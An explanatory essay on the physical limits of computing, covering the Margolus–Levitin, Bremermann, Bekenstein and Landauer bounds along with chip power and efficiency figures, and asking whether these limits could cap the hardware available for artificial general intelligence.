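# Physical limits of computing and whether they bound the hardware available for artificial general intelligence

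## What a limit on computing is and when it would matter for general AI

A limit on computing is a bound on how fast a computer can work, how much it can store, or how little energy and space it needs for the job. Some of these bounds follow from the laws of nature, while others come from the materials engineers use, old design decisions, or budgets. People discuss them in the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do all or nearly all the cognitive work that people do, because AI uses a great deal of computing power. If computers cannot keep improving forever, they may stop before anyone has enough computing power to build AGI.

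Whether that follows depends on which limit one has in mind, and on some arithmetic in units that need a short introduction.

### Transistors, operations and joules

Computers handle information as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and eight bits make a byte. They process bits with transistors, microscopic switches that pass or block an electric current depending on the voltage on a terminal called the gate. A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds a great many transistors and the wiring between them. Almost all current chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, which turns most of the energy stored at each switch into heat. Memory holds bits until the processor needs them.

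AI mostly runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which can perform many calculations at once, as USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, explains. One example is the Rubin GPU, which the American company NVIDIA is selling in 2026. It has 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA, and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor.

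The unit of work is the FLOP, one operation such as an addition or a multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. A processor's speed is the number of FLOPs it performs each second (FLOP/s). It depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, so speeds in different number formats are not comparable. The NVIDIA datasheet of June 2026 lists one Rubin's peak speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (the format FP16), 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8 bits (FP8) and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4 bits (FP4). The headline FP4 figure of 50 × 10¹⁵ also counts operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero.

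A joule is about the energy needed to lift an apple by one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. NVIDIA's datasheet bases its performance projections on 1,800 watts per Rubin, whereas Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, reported a final rating of 2,300 watts. Energy efficiency is speed divided by power, measured in operations per joule (FLOP/J). Rubin's efficiency in FP16 is 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J at the lower wattage and 1.7 × 10¹² at the higher, or about two trillion operations per joule.

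An AI model consists largely of parameters, learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm works through a huge body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model on new input, called inference, normally leaves the parameters unchanged. Training and inference place different demands on hardware. Training is a large job done once, its size is measured in total FLOP (the training compute), and slower hardware can still do it given more time. For inference, FLOP/s matters because somebody is usually waiting for the answer, and the hardware also needs enough memory to hold the parameters.

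The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One Rubin GPU running at its FP16 peak would need about 800 years to do that much computation, but large models are trained on many chips at once. NVIDIA gives the specifications of a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the site's other power use. At peak speed, that site would finish in a little over a week. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, so both times are too short, but their ratio gives a fair idea of how much using many chips shortens training.

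### Four kinds of limit

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. Two processors 300 metres apart in the same hall therefore need at least a microsecond to pass a bit from one to the other. Replacing copper with optical links does not remove this limit, because light in a waveguide obeys the same maximum speed, as Markov (2014) points out in *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*. Physical law also sets the Landauer limit, the least heat released when a computer erases one bit. Limits of this kind apply even to machines that nobody has invented yet, but the physicist Seth Lloyd warns in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that there is no guarantee designers will ever reach them, however ingenious they become. A large gap between today's chips and a physical limit therefore does not show that any known technology can close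 it.

Intel met a more local limit in 2004, when it cancelled a processor meant to run at 4 gigahertz, or four billion clock ticks per second, because of heat. Power in these circuits grows with the clock frequency and with the square of the supply voltage, as Markov explains, and the Intel design concentrated so much power in a small area that it needed awkward cooling. The speed of light had not ruled the design out, since light travels 7.5 centimetres in one such tick. Manufacturers kept their clocks between 1 and 6 gigahertz and put several processor cores on each chip instead. Slower cores at a lower voltage can save energy by sharing the work, provided that dividing it does not add too much overhead. Intel's limit belonged to one technology, CMOS as engineers then knew how to build and cool it, and the amount of computing on a chip kept growing after clock rates stalled.

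A limit set by physical law can be hard to tell apart from a limit of a particular technology. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and diffraction, the spreading of light waves, limits how small a spot a lens can focus. For the industry's 193-nanometre lasers, the textbook formula gives features of about 69 nanometres. Yet manufacturers used the same lasers for the generations they call 45 nm down to 14 nm, which are now trade names rather than measurements. They lit the masks at an angle and distorted the mask patterns so that the blurred image came out right. Markov classifies the diffraction limit as fundamental but remarks that some limits are "formulated to be broken". It may be more exact to say that the law of diffraction held but the inference about feature size was wrong, because the formula describes one focused spot and the engineers had found other ways to make a pattern.

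A limit set by a design convention is much easier to remove than one set by physics. A processor finds each byte of memory by a number, its address, and an address of n bits can name 2ⁿ bytes. With 32 bits, that is about 4.3 gigabytes, and a single Rubin carries 67 times as much. Engineers had chosen the 32-bit width, and no physical law prevented them from switching to a wider one. Wider addresses don't supply the memory itself, so manufacturers still have to make the chips, which use as much energy as before.

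The last limits are money, power supply and factory capacity. In *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, NVIDIA calls power the "inescapable constraint" of AI infrastructure. NVIDIA has a reason to say so because it sells efficient chips, but power plants do take years to build. Chip factories do too. Intel expects one of its new plants in Arizona to be ready for production around 2028, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, according to USCC. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning and operating a Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour, or about $1.25 billion a year for the 40,000 chips of the 100-megawatt site.

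Supply limits can change without any technical progress. A second power line of the same size would let the owner run another 40,000 chips, even if they were no more efficient than the first 40,000. Doubling chip efficiency would let the original line support twice as much computing, but the owner would still have to obtain and pay for the chips. Neither change would affect the Landauer limit. Evidence that engineers have overcome one obstacle, or failed to, applies only to that obstacle.

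### One chip and all chips together

Many of the best-known limits concern a single chip, and designers often respond to them by using more than one. Lithography machines can print a circuit only up to a certain size in one exposure, so NVIDIA builds each Rubin from two pieces of silicon of that maximum size, joined in one package by a fast connection. Designers can also get around a chip's memory limit by using several chips. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion parameters of the model Kimi K3 alone fill the memory of about six Rubins in a 4-bit format, or about four in a tighter format of roughly 3 bits per parameter. The model is too large for one Rubin, but people can run it across several.

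The largest AI machines have gained computing power both by using more chips and by using faster ones. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the ten leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year in 16-bit arithmetic. The number of chips in the top systems grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the performance of each chip. If chips had stopped improving, the growth in their number would still have raised total performance 1.6-fold a year, as long as buyers could get enough money, factory capacity and electricity.

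Two small equations keep these things apart. If n chips each perform r operations per second, the total is

H = n × r.

If the same chips draw a total power P, in watts, and perform η operations per joule, then also

H = P × η.

A limit on r or η applies to one chip, and it sets a maximum for H only when combined with a maximum for n or P. The equations overstate what large systems can do, because they assume that the work divides neatly among the chips and that the chips do not spend time waiting for data from one another. A limit on the traffic between chips therefore limits the whole system, however good the chips are.

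### When a limit binds

A physical limit on computing matters for AGI only if it is binding, which means that hardware would reach the limit before there is enough hardware for AGI. If the most computing that a limit allows is C, and AGI needs N, the limit binds when C is smaller than N. A real limit can make no difference to a given project. The speed of light, for example, limits every computer, but most users never need to think about it.

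Engineers use "binding" in much the same way. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes how a large training run has to divide its calculations into slices for the GPUs, and how memory speed "might become binding" once the slices are thin enough. Before that point, the memory has the same maximum speed, but it doesn't slow the run down. Markov similarly distinguishes loose limits from tight ones, which obstruct the long-term improvement of some important quantity. A tight limit isn't always binding, however. The limit on clock frequency has been tight for two decades, but it binds for AGI only if AGI needs a faster clock rather than more cores.

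A hypothetical example shows how much depends on N. If efficiency never rose above Rubin's 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP16, a system that needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would draw 450 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the 100-megawatt site. A system that needed 10²⁴ FLOP/s would draw 450 gigawatts, which is close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. The same efficiency ceiling would very probably constrain the second system while hardly affecting the first.

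Limits also differ in how long they last. A shortage of factories may bind in one year and be gone five years later, and a limit of CMOS lasts as long as CMOS is in use. Only a law of physics binds permanently, if it binds at all. A temporary limit is enough to argue that AGI will arrive late, but an argument that it will never arrive needs a permanent limit, or at least one that nobody will ever find worth removing.

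### The argument in three premises

The case against AGI from the limits of hardware, a version of which the AI researcher Tim Dettmers defends in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, comes down to this:

1. Computing per joule, per unit of chip area and per machine has a ceiling.
2. That ceiling caps the total amount of hardware that anyone can have.
3. AGI needs more hardware than the cap allows.

If all three premises are true, nobody can build AGI. The logic is sound, so any dispute has to be about the premises, and testing them takes different kinds of evidence.

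The first premise is a matter of physics and engineering. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave an early version of it in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), writing that software always needs hardware and that this creates strict theoretical limits that no future kind of hardware will overcome. The premise as stated above is broader, since a limit could also come from CMOS or from the way designers build a machine.

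The second premise extends the argument from a single chip to all chips together. To get from a maximum for η or r to a maximum for H, the argument must also claim that power (P) and the number of chips (n) will stop growing, or that adding more of them will eventually stop helping. These claims depend on economics, the supply of electricity, and the problem of moving data between many machines.

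The third premise concerns N, the amount of computing that AGI would take. Measuring a chip cannot determine N, so estimates have to start from something else, such as the human brain or the training compute of existing models. The argument must also use the same limit throughout. If the first premise establishes a limit set by physical law, the third cannot substitute the much lower limit of present-day CMOS.

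## Limits on speed and storage from quantum mechanics and gravity

The best-known physical limits on computing are the Margolus–Levitin bound and Bremermann's limit on speed, and the Bekenstein bound on storage. They are the strongest candidates for what Yampolskiy describes as limits that no future hardware will overcome. All three rise with the machine's energy, and their well-known values count its whole mass as energy by Einstein's E = mc², which gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram.

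### How fast a physical system can change

Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal when a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A bit needs two such states, one for 0 and one for 1. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E cannot move from one state to an orthogonal one in less than

t = h/4E = πħ/2E,

where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and ħ is h divided by 2π. The system can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second.

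The proof is short. A quantum state is in general a combination of several energies Eₙ, each with a weight pₙ, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ).

It begins at 1 and has to reach 0 for the two states to be orthogonal. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting Eₙt/ħ for x and averaging over the energies gives

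Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts both vanish, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1. That is the bound.

The theorem assumes an isolated system and measures energy from the system's lowest possible level. The rate 2E/πħ applies to a system that alternates between two states. A computer running a long program has to keep reaching new states, and Margolus and Levitin show that the maximum rate for a long sequence is half as high, about 3 × 10³³ changes per second for each joule. For one kilogram, the two-state limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ changes per second, which is the figure people usually quote, and the limit for a long sequence is 2.7 × 10⁵⁰.

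Real devices reach the bound on a small scale. Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that quantum computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance flip their bits as fast as the theorem allows, given the small energy of the interaction that flips them. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that attains the bound exactly. None of them has some probability of being in each of its possible states, as anything warm does, so a warm object always falls somewhat short of the bound.

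Bremermann's limit is older and less secure than the Margolus–Levitin bound. Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed it in 1962 as a limit on communication. *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* describes how he used quantum theory to find the range of frequencies that a given energy makes available to a signal, then put that range into Claude Shannon's formula for how many bits per second a channel can carry. The result is mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. This is a quarter of the Margolus–Levitin figure, but the two are consistent because Bremermann's limit applies to bits sent and the Margolus–Levitin bound to changes of state. Lloyd reports several criticisms of Bremermann's reasoning, including that it misreads the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin bound is the better one to use for the speed of a computer.

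### How much information fits into a region

Entropy, in this context, measures how many distinguishable states a system could be in. With N possible states, it can hold log₂ N bits. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the entropy of matter with energy E inside a sphere of radius R has a maximum proportional to R × E. In bits, the maximum is

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2),

where c is the speed of light. With mc² for E, this comes to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so a kilogram inside it could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

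Bekenstein proposed the bound to preserve the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids total entropy to fall, when a black hole swallows matter along with its entropy. According to Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, the original terms were ambiguous, and physicists argued about the bound until Horacio Casini gave a precise version. Casini's version concerns how well an observer confined to a region can distinguish matter there from empty space. Hayden and Wang call the popular reading, a general limit on the information that matter can carry, "folklore rather than established fact". They tested the bound on a model in which a stationary sender signals to an accelerating receiver. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed it. A weaker quantum resource, the zero-bit, did not obey it until they restricted the sender's space and energy as well. Computer memory stores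 ordinary bits, so this exception probably matters little here, but the formula still needs careful interpretation.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In 2000, Lloyd calculated the physical limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were converted into usable energy, its maximum speed, given by the Margolus–Levitin rate, would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more logic gates would not raise this total, because each gate would have less energy and run more slowly.

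Lloyd estimated the memory from the entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy can have in a litre, treating the energy as pure light. The energy of radiation in a given volume grows with the fourth power of its temperature, so the energy and volume together fix the temperature at 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvin. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which comes to 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, gives 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. Other kinds of particle would add only a little. This figure is nearly 10¹¹ times smaller than the Bekenstein bound for a sphere of the same mass and volume, because the bound allows for any arrangement of the energy, whereas Lloyd's calculation is for an actual substance.

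Maximizing a computer's memory would make it extremely hot. Matter has the most possible states, and so can store the most information, when none of its energy remains in the mass of atoms. A kilogram converted in this way is a plasma at roughly a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion.

The laptop would also be hard to cool, because any computer makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which releases heat. Lloyd calculates that the laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. He concludes that such a machine would have to run well below its maximum speed.

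Squeezing the kilogram into a smaller space reduces its memory but not its maximum speed. At the limit it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, which can hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly what the Bekenstein formula gives for that radius. This is about as much as the high-bandwidth memory of 17,000 Rubin GPUs. The hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. It is doubtful that anyone could program it, even in principle. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, argue that correcting its errors would take more information than the hole can store, even for very small holes.

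Lloyd's figures for ordinary matter are more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons did the computing, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times a second. That makes 10⁴⁰ operations per second without an explosion. Getting data in and out would still be a problem, because reading even 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits per second would take thousands of years.

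### Comparison with a current AI processor

The ultimate laptop's speed is in different units from a Rubin GPU's 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP16, so the factor of 10³⁵ by which the GPU appears slower is a poor measure of the difference between them.

A FLOP involves many elementary state changes, the smallest steps a physical system can take from one distinguishable state to another. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand elementary logic operations such as AND and NOT, and on a chip each of those moves many electrons. Reilly and Lloyd write of millions of electrons per gate. That looks too high for a modern transistor, since the capacitance they give for one, 0.1 femtofarad, corresponds to only about 600 electrons at one volt. Either way, most of the physical change in a FLOP is unnecessary for the logic. Lloyd explains that designers use many electrons for each bit because this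 makes chips reliable and easier to manufacture.

Energy use gives another estimate of how many logic operations a FLOP takes. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that one logic operation releases about 10⁻¹⁶ joules of heat. Rubin uses 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP in FP16, assuming it draws 1,800 watts, so one FLOP uses about as much energy as 4,500 such operations. The number of transistors that switch per FLOP is smaller, because memory and wiring use part of the power.

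Most of the factor of 10³⁵ comes from counting the energy in the chip's mass, which takes no part in the computing. If E is instead the 10⁻¹⁶ joules that a single logic operation uses, the Margolus–Levitin bound allows a change of state in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. One tick of a 2-gigahertz clock is still about 300 million times as long.

The Margolus–Levitin bound of 3 × 10³³ changes per second per joule sets no maximum for FLOP/J, because the two refer to different energy. In the bound, E is the energy present in the machine while it works, which the machine can in principle keep and reuse. The joules in FLOP/J are energy the chip has consumed and turned into heat.

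### Jordan's objection

The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets a minimum time for a system to reach an orthogonal state. Applying it to computing requires the further assumption that every logic operation brings the machine into an orthogonal state. *Ultimate Limits to Computation* (2021) explains this step in Lloyd's argument. His gates act on classical states, and any two different classical states are orthogonal, so each gate that changes the state needs at least the minimum time.

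A quantum computer need not enter a new orthogonal state at every step. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a machine with a row of extra quantum bits that serves as a clock, recording how many gates the machine has applied. If the clock always had a definite reading, each step would produce an orthogonal state. Jordan instead starts the clock in a broad wave spread over about as many readings as the program has gates, G. He adds gates that do nothing at both ends of the program, so that the real work has not begun at the start and is complete at the finish. As the wave drifts along the row, its state after each step overlaps almost entirely with its state before, and the whole run passes through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is.

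The G gates together therefore take about as long as the minimum time a system with that energy needs to flip one bit. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated and the gates stay in order. In Jordan's example, the machine has at least an 88 percent chance of having finished the program when someone reads the result. The ratio of speed to energy grows in proportion to G, without limit.

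Jordan's result is about low energy more than high speed. If the forces between the parts keep a fixed strength, longer programs let his machine run on less and less energy, but not faster and faster. Making it run faster and faster at constant energy would require stronger forces, and Jordan leaves open whether any design can avoid that. It is also not known whether such a machine could tolerate noise. Jordan doubts that the universe permits unlimited speed. He derives a limit by assuming a maximum density of quantum bits and a maximum signal speed, since a gate on two neighbouring bits cannot finish before a signal has crossed the gap between them. At the speed of light and a spacing of 0.2 nanometres, about the distance between atoms, that takes roughly 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

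Physicists who have addressed Jordan's point seem to have accepted it. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, agrees that energy alone does not determine computational speed and that realistic bounds need assumptions about density and transmission. Reilly and Lloyd nevertheless restate the old bound as a general limit on logical operations, without citing Jordan. They say that quantum computers reach the bound if E means the energy of the interactions that carry out the gates. This may partly answer Jordan's objection, because Jordan suggests that capping the strength of those interactions could be enough to restore a speed limit.

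### What a forecaster can take from these bounds

Limits that lie far beyond present technology may still be worth working out. Frank argues in *Physical Limits of Computing* that the basic principles of physics will probably stand for decades, so bounds derived from them give forecasters a firm basis even when future devices are unknown. The bounds show that exponential growth in computing per kilogram has to end, but they give almost no indication of when. Lloyd noted that the trend of his day would need another 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop, and he thought it highly unlikely to last that long.

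By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. At a thousand operations per FLOP, that is 10³⁷ FLOP/s, or ten trillion times the 10²⁴ FLOP/s of a hypothetical system that would draw 450 gigawatts on Rubin chips. Even if AGI needed a million times the computing power of that system, this limit would not rule it out. If Jordan's objection is right, the speed limit set by energy is even looser than Lloyd thought, so the objection does not support the case against AGI either.

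These bounds almost certainly do not limit the hardware available for artificial general intelligence, but a machine can be far from one physical limit and close to another. Heat would stop a machine that erased a bit with every operation at room temperature long before it reached the Margolus–Levitin bound. If the kilogram performed those 10⁴⁰ operations per second this way, it would have to give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts under the Landauer limit, more than a million times the power humanity uses.

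## The least energy needed to erase a bit

The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases a bit. Rolf Landauer derived it at IBM in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to a standard value, usually 0, by a procedure that works the same way whether the bit was 0 or 1 before. Computers do this constantly, whenever they write new data over old data.

### Deriving the limit from a one-particle memory

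The simplest memory to analyse is a box that holds a single gas particle and has a removable partition in the middle. The bit is 0 if the particle is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. The walls are at temperature T, and the particle exchanges heat with them as it bounces around.

To erase the bit, one removes the partition so the particle can move through the whole box. One then slowly pushes a piston in from the right until only the left half of the box remains, and puts the partition back. The particle is now on the left, whichever side it started on.

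A single particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Compressing the gas from the full volume V₀ to half of it therefore takes the work

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV (from V₀/2 to V₀) = kT ln 2.

The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is the same at the end as at the start. All the work has gone into the walls as heat.

No cleverer procedure can do better, because of the second law of thermodynamics. A system that could be in any of N equally likely states has an entropy of k ln N. Erasure halves the number of states the memory could be in, so its entropy changes by

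ΔS = k ln(N/2) − k ln N = −k ln 2.

Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q adds Q/T to the entropy of surroundings at temperature T, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

The minimum does not depend on the size of the box or the mass of the particle. It also applies to a bit stored in a magnet or an electric charge, provided that the states for 0 and 1 have equal entropy.

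Frank traces the result to the reversibility of the laws of physics. Two different states of the whole world can never develop into the same state, so when erasure reduces a memory's two possible states to one, the difference between them must survive elsewhere. In practice it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings, where nobody can read it.

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. A colder chip has a lower limit, but refrigerating it doesn't reduce the total energy needed. A refrigerator that moves heat from a chip at temperature T₁ to a room at T₂ needs at least T₂/T₁ − 1 joules of work per joule of heat, which brings the total minimum back up to kT₂ ln 2 per bit.

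People often confuse the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, with kT, the typical scale of thermal energy. At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44 percent more than the limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), for example, gives kT ln 2 as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error has little effect on the paper's results, because its other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

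### Laboratory tests

Nobody could test Landauer's result for five decades, until physicists were able to track a single particle closely enough to calculate, from its path and the forces on it, how much heat it gave off. Bérut and colleagues published the first such test in 2012. They used focused laser light to hold a microscopic bead in liquid, and shaped the light so that the bead had two resting places, or wells, separated by an energy barrier. One well represented 0 and the other 1.

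Their erasure followed the same steps as the one with the box. They lowered the barrier, pushed the bead towards the chosen well for an adjustable time τ, and raised the barrier again. A full cycle lasted τ plus two seconds. According to *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025), the average heat fell to Landauer's value in the limit of slow erasure.

An incomplete erasure can take less energy than kT ln 2 because it removes less entropy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the tests, describes an experiment with laser traps in which some erasures failed because the researchers did not fully control the shape of the wells. The bound for these partial erasures ranged from 0.13 to 0.49 kT. A later experiment erased the bit completely and reached the full Landauer limit of kT ln 2.

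Other groups have tested the principle with electrical circuits, nanomagnets (which store a bit in their direction of magnetization) and single trapped ions. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the latest tests, which used a tiny vibrating beam called a cantilever. The beam swings about 1,090 times a second, and the warmth of the surrounding air makes its tip jitter by about a nanometre. An electronic feedback loop pushes on the beam so that it behaves as if it had two wells with a barrier of 12.5 kT between them. With slow erasures, lasting about a hundred times as long as the beam takes to settle, the group had already come within 1 percent of the Landauer limit.

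These devices have little in common with computer memory. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), Shimizu, Chida and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT built and tested a silicon cell much closer to it. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as electric charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. The group could count single electrons in their cell at room temperature. They repeated the erasure 1,998 times and calculated the heat from the electrons' movements.

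Shimizu and colleagues never reached the Landauer limit with the DRAM cell, even when they erased it so slowly that speed should not have mattered. A capacitor has a single energy well, and changing the voltage only shifts that well. When the voltage returns to its middle setting after a write, the stored charge is no longer at the bottom of the well. At the next erasure it falls back to the bottom and releases its energy as heat, however slow the other steps are. In the run they describe in most detail, their formula gives about 4.3 kT of heat, six times the limit, with roughly one error in 600. They expect the same problem in much of modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors.

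The laboratory figures also exclude the energy used by equipment around the memory. Shimizu and colleagues do not count the sensor that reads the charge, and lasers or feedback electronics use far more than kT. The experiments support Landauer's value for the memory itself, which is all his principle covers, but nobody has yet built a whole machine that works near the limit.

### Objections to the principle

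Much of the philosophical argument concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that watches the molecules of a gas and sorts the fast from the slow. The demon seems able to extract work from a gas at a single temperature, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Charles Bennett of IBM answered that the demon has to record what it sees and eventually erase those records, and by Landauer's principle the erasure takes at least as much work as the demon extracted.

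The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in the late 1990s that this answer is either unnecessary or circular. If the demon is subject to the second law, it must fail with or without Landauer's principle. If it isn't, a principle derived from the second law can't be relied on to stop it. Bennett accepted that the principle was in a sense a consequence of the second law, but thought it still explained why the demon fails. The objection seems fair as a point about demons, but it matters much less for computing, where the aim is to work out what the second law implies for a machine that obeys it.

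Norton also objects to the derivation. The particle is always in one half of the box, even if nobody knows which, so it may be wrong to count both halves as states the memory "could be in". On his view, the standard example needs energy because removing the partition lets the gas expand freely, and no one had shown that every method of erasure includes such a wasteful step. James Ladyman and colleagues replied with a proof that does not rely on counting both halves as possible states. They imagined a device that erases a bit with less energy than the limit and coupled it to a one-particle engine. Over many cycles, the combination would turn heat from a single source into work, which the second law forbids.

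Norton is right that knowing where the particle is makes a difference. Someone who knows it is on the right can move the walls of its half across to the left without compressing the gas, and need not produce any heat. But that knowledge has to be stored, and clearing the record later releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. Keeping a separate list of a computer's bits therefore only delays the release of heat.

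Another apparent exception is a memory with wells of different sizes. The 2025 review reports that erasing such a bit can take less work than kT ln 2, because a particle that ends up in the larger well has more room than it had on average before erasure. But reusing the memory means sometimes moving the particle back into the smaller well, and this compression takes extra work that cancels the saving over a full cycle of writing and erasing.

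### The cost of speed

Bérut's bead gave off more heat when the researchers moved it faster, and the same is true of every device tested so far. For a particle in a liquid, the least average work for an erasure that takes a time τ is

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where B is roughly the time the particle would need to drift from one well to the other unaided. Halving the duration doubles the extra cost.

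Barros and colleagues found the same pattern for slow erasures with the cantilever, with B equal to about 4.2 swings. An erasure lasting 20 swings, or 18 milliseconds, therefore takes about 0.90 kT, 30 percent above the Landauer limit. The formula fails for erasures shorter than the beam's settling time of about two swings, because the heat has no time to escape into the air. Compressing the beam's motion into half the space then doubles its temperature, which alone takes an average of kT of work instead of kT ln 2, and moving the wells quickly takes more. For an erasure in a single swing, the best way of moving the wells that the group found with machine learning needed a quarter of the work of the simple method.

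The extra energy needed to erase a bit faster depends on how long the erasure takes relative to the device's settling time, so measurements on a cantilever that takes milliseconds don't directly give the figure for a transistor. They do show that the extra energy need not be large, since the cantilever used no more than a small multiple of the minimum energy even when each erasure lasted only a few settling times.

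### The cost of reliability

Reliability is more expensive. A memory holds its bit because of an energy barrier, and now and then the random motion of heat carries the memory over it. The chance of this on any one occasion is about exp(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. If E were equal to the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, the chance would be one half, and the memory would be useless. For one error in 10¹⁵,

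E = kT ln(10¹⁵) ≈ 35 kT,

or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at 300 kelvin. This is 50 times the Landauer limit.

An error rate of one in 10¹⁵ is too high for a large chip. If a tenth of a Rubin GPU's 336 billion transistors switched at every tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, there would be about 67,000 errors a second. The barrier grows only with the logarithm of the reliability, so reducing the rate to one in 10²⁵, or about one error every 41 hours, takes a barrier of about 58 kT. Ho and colleagues cite published estimates of the minimum for an ordinary transistor that range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switch, or about 7 to 145 kT.

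A machine can recover the energy it spends raising a barrier, so a high barrier doesn't by itself produce heat. The cantilever's barrier of 12.5 kT was 18 times the Landauer limit, yet slow erasures released no more heat than the limit. Ordinary CMOS chips lose most of this energy because they charge and discharge their transistors abruptly. As a result, the DRAM cell's heat per erasure rises as errors become rarer. Extending the formula of Shimizu and colleagues to one error in 10¹⁵ gives about 32 kT, close to the height of the barrier in the simple estimate.

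Even so, computers could use far less energy than they do now before reaching these limits. If each FLOP erased a thousand bits at the Landauer limit, the hypothetical system of 10²⁴ FLOP/s would need 2.9 megawatts, rather than the 450 gigawatts it would draw on Rubin chips. At 35 kT per erasure, which allows for reliability, it would need about 140 megawatts, a little more than NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site. These are minimums for the logic alone, and a real machine also uses energy to move data. But if AGI needs no more computing than this, the Landauer limit does not restrict its hardware, even at the higher figure.

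### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. In reversible computing, as IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines it, every step can also run backwards, so the output always determines the input. Ordinary logic is not reversible. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs may have been 00, 01 or 10, and the gate has lost the information about which.

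The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs, a, b and c. It passes a and b through unchanged, and flips c if both a and b are 1. If c starts as 0, the third output is a AND b. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs. Engineers can build any logic circuit from such gates, but each one produces extra outputs that the calculation no longer needs. The computer must either keep these outputs, which fills its memory, or erase them, which uses at least the Landauer minimum energy for each bit.

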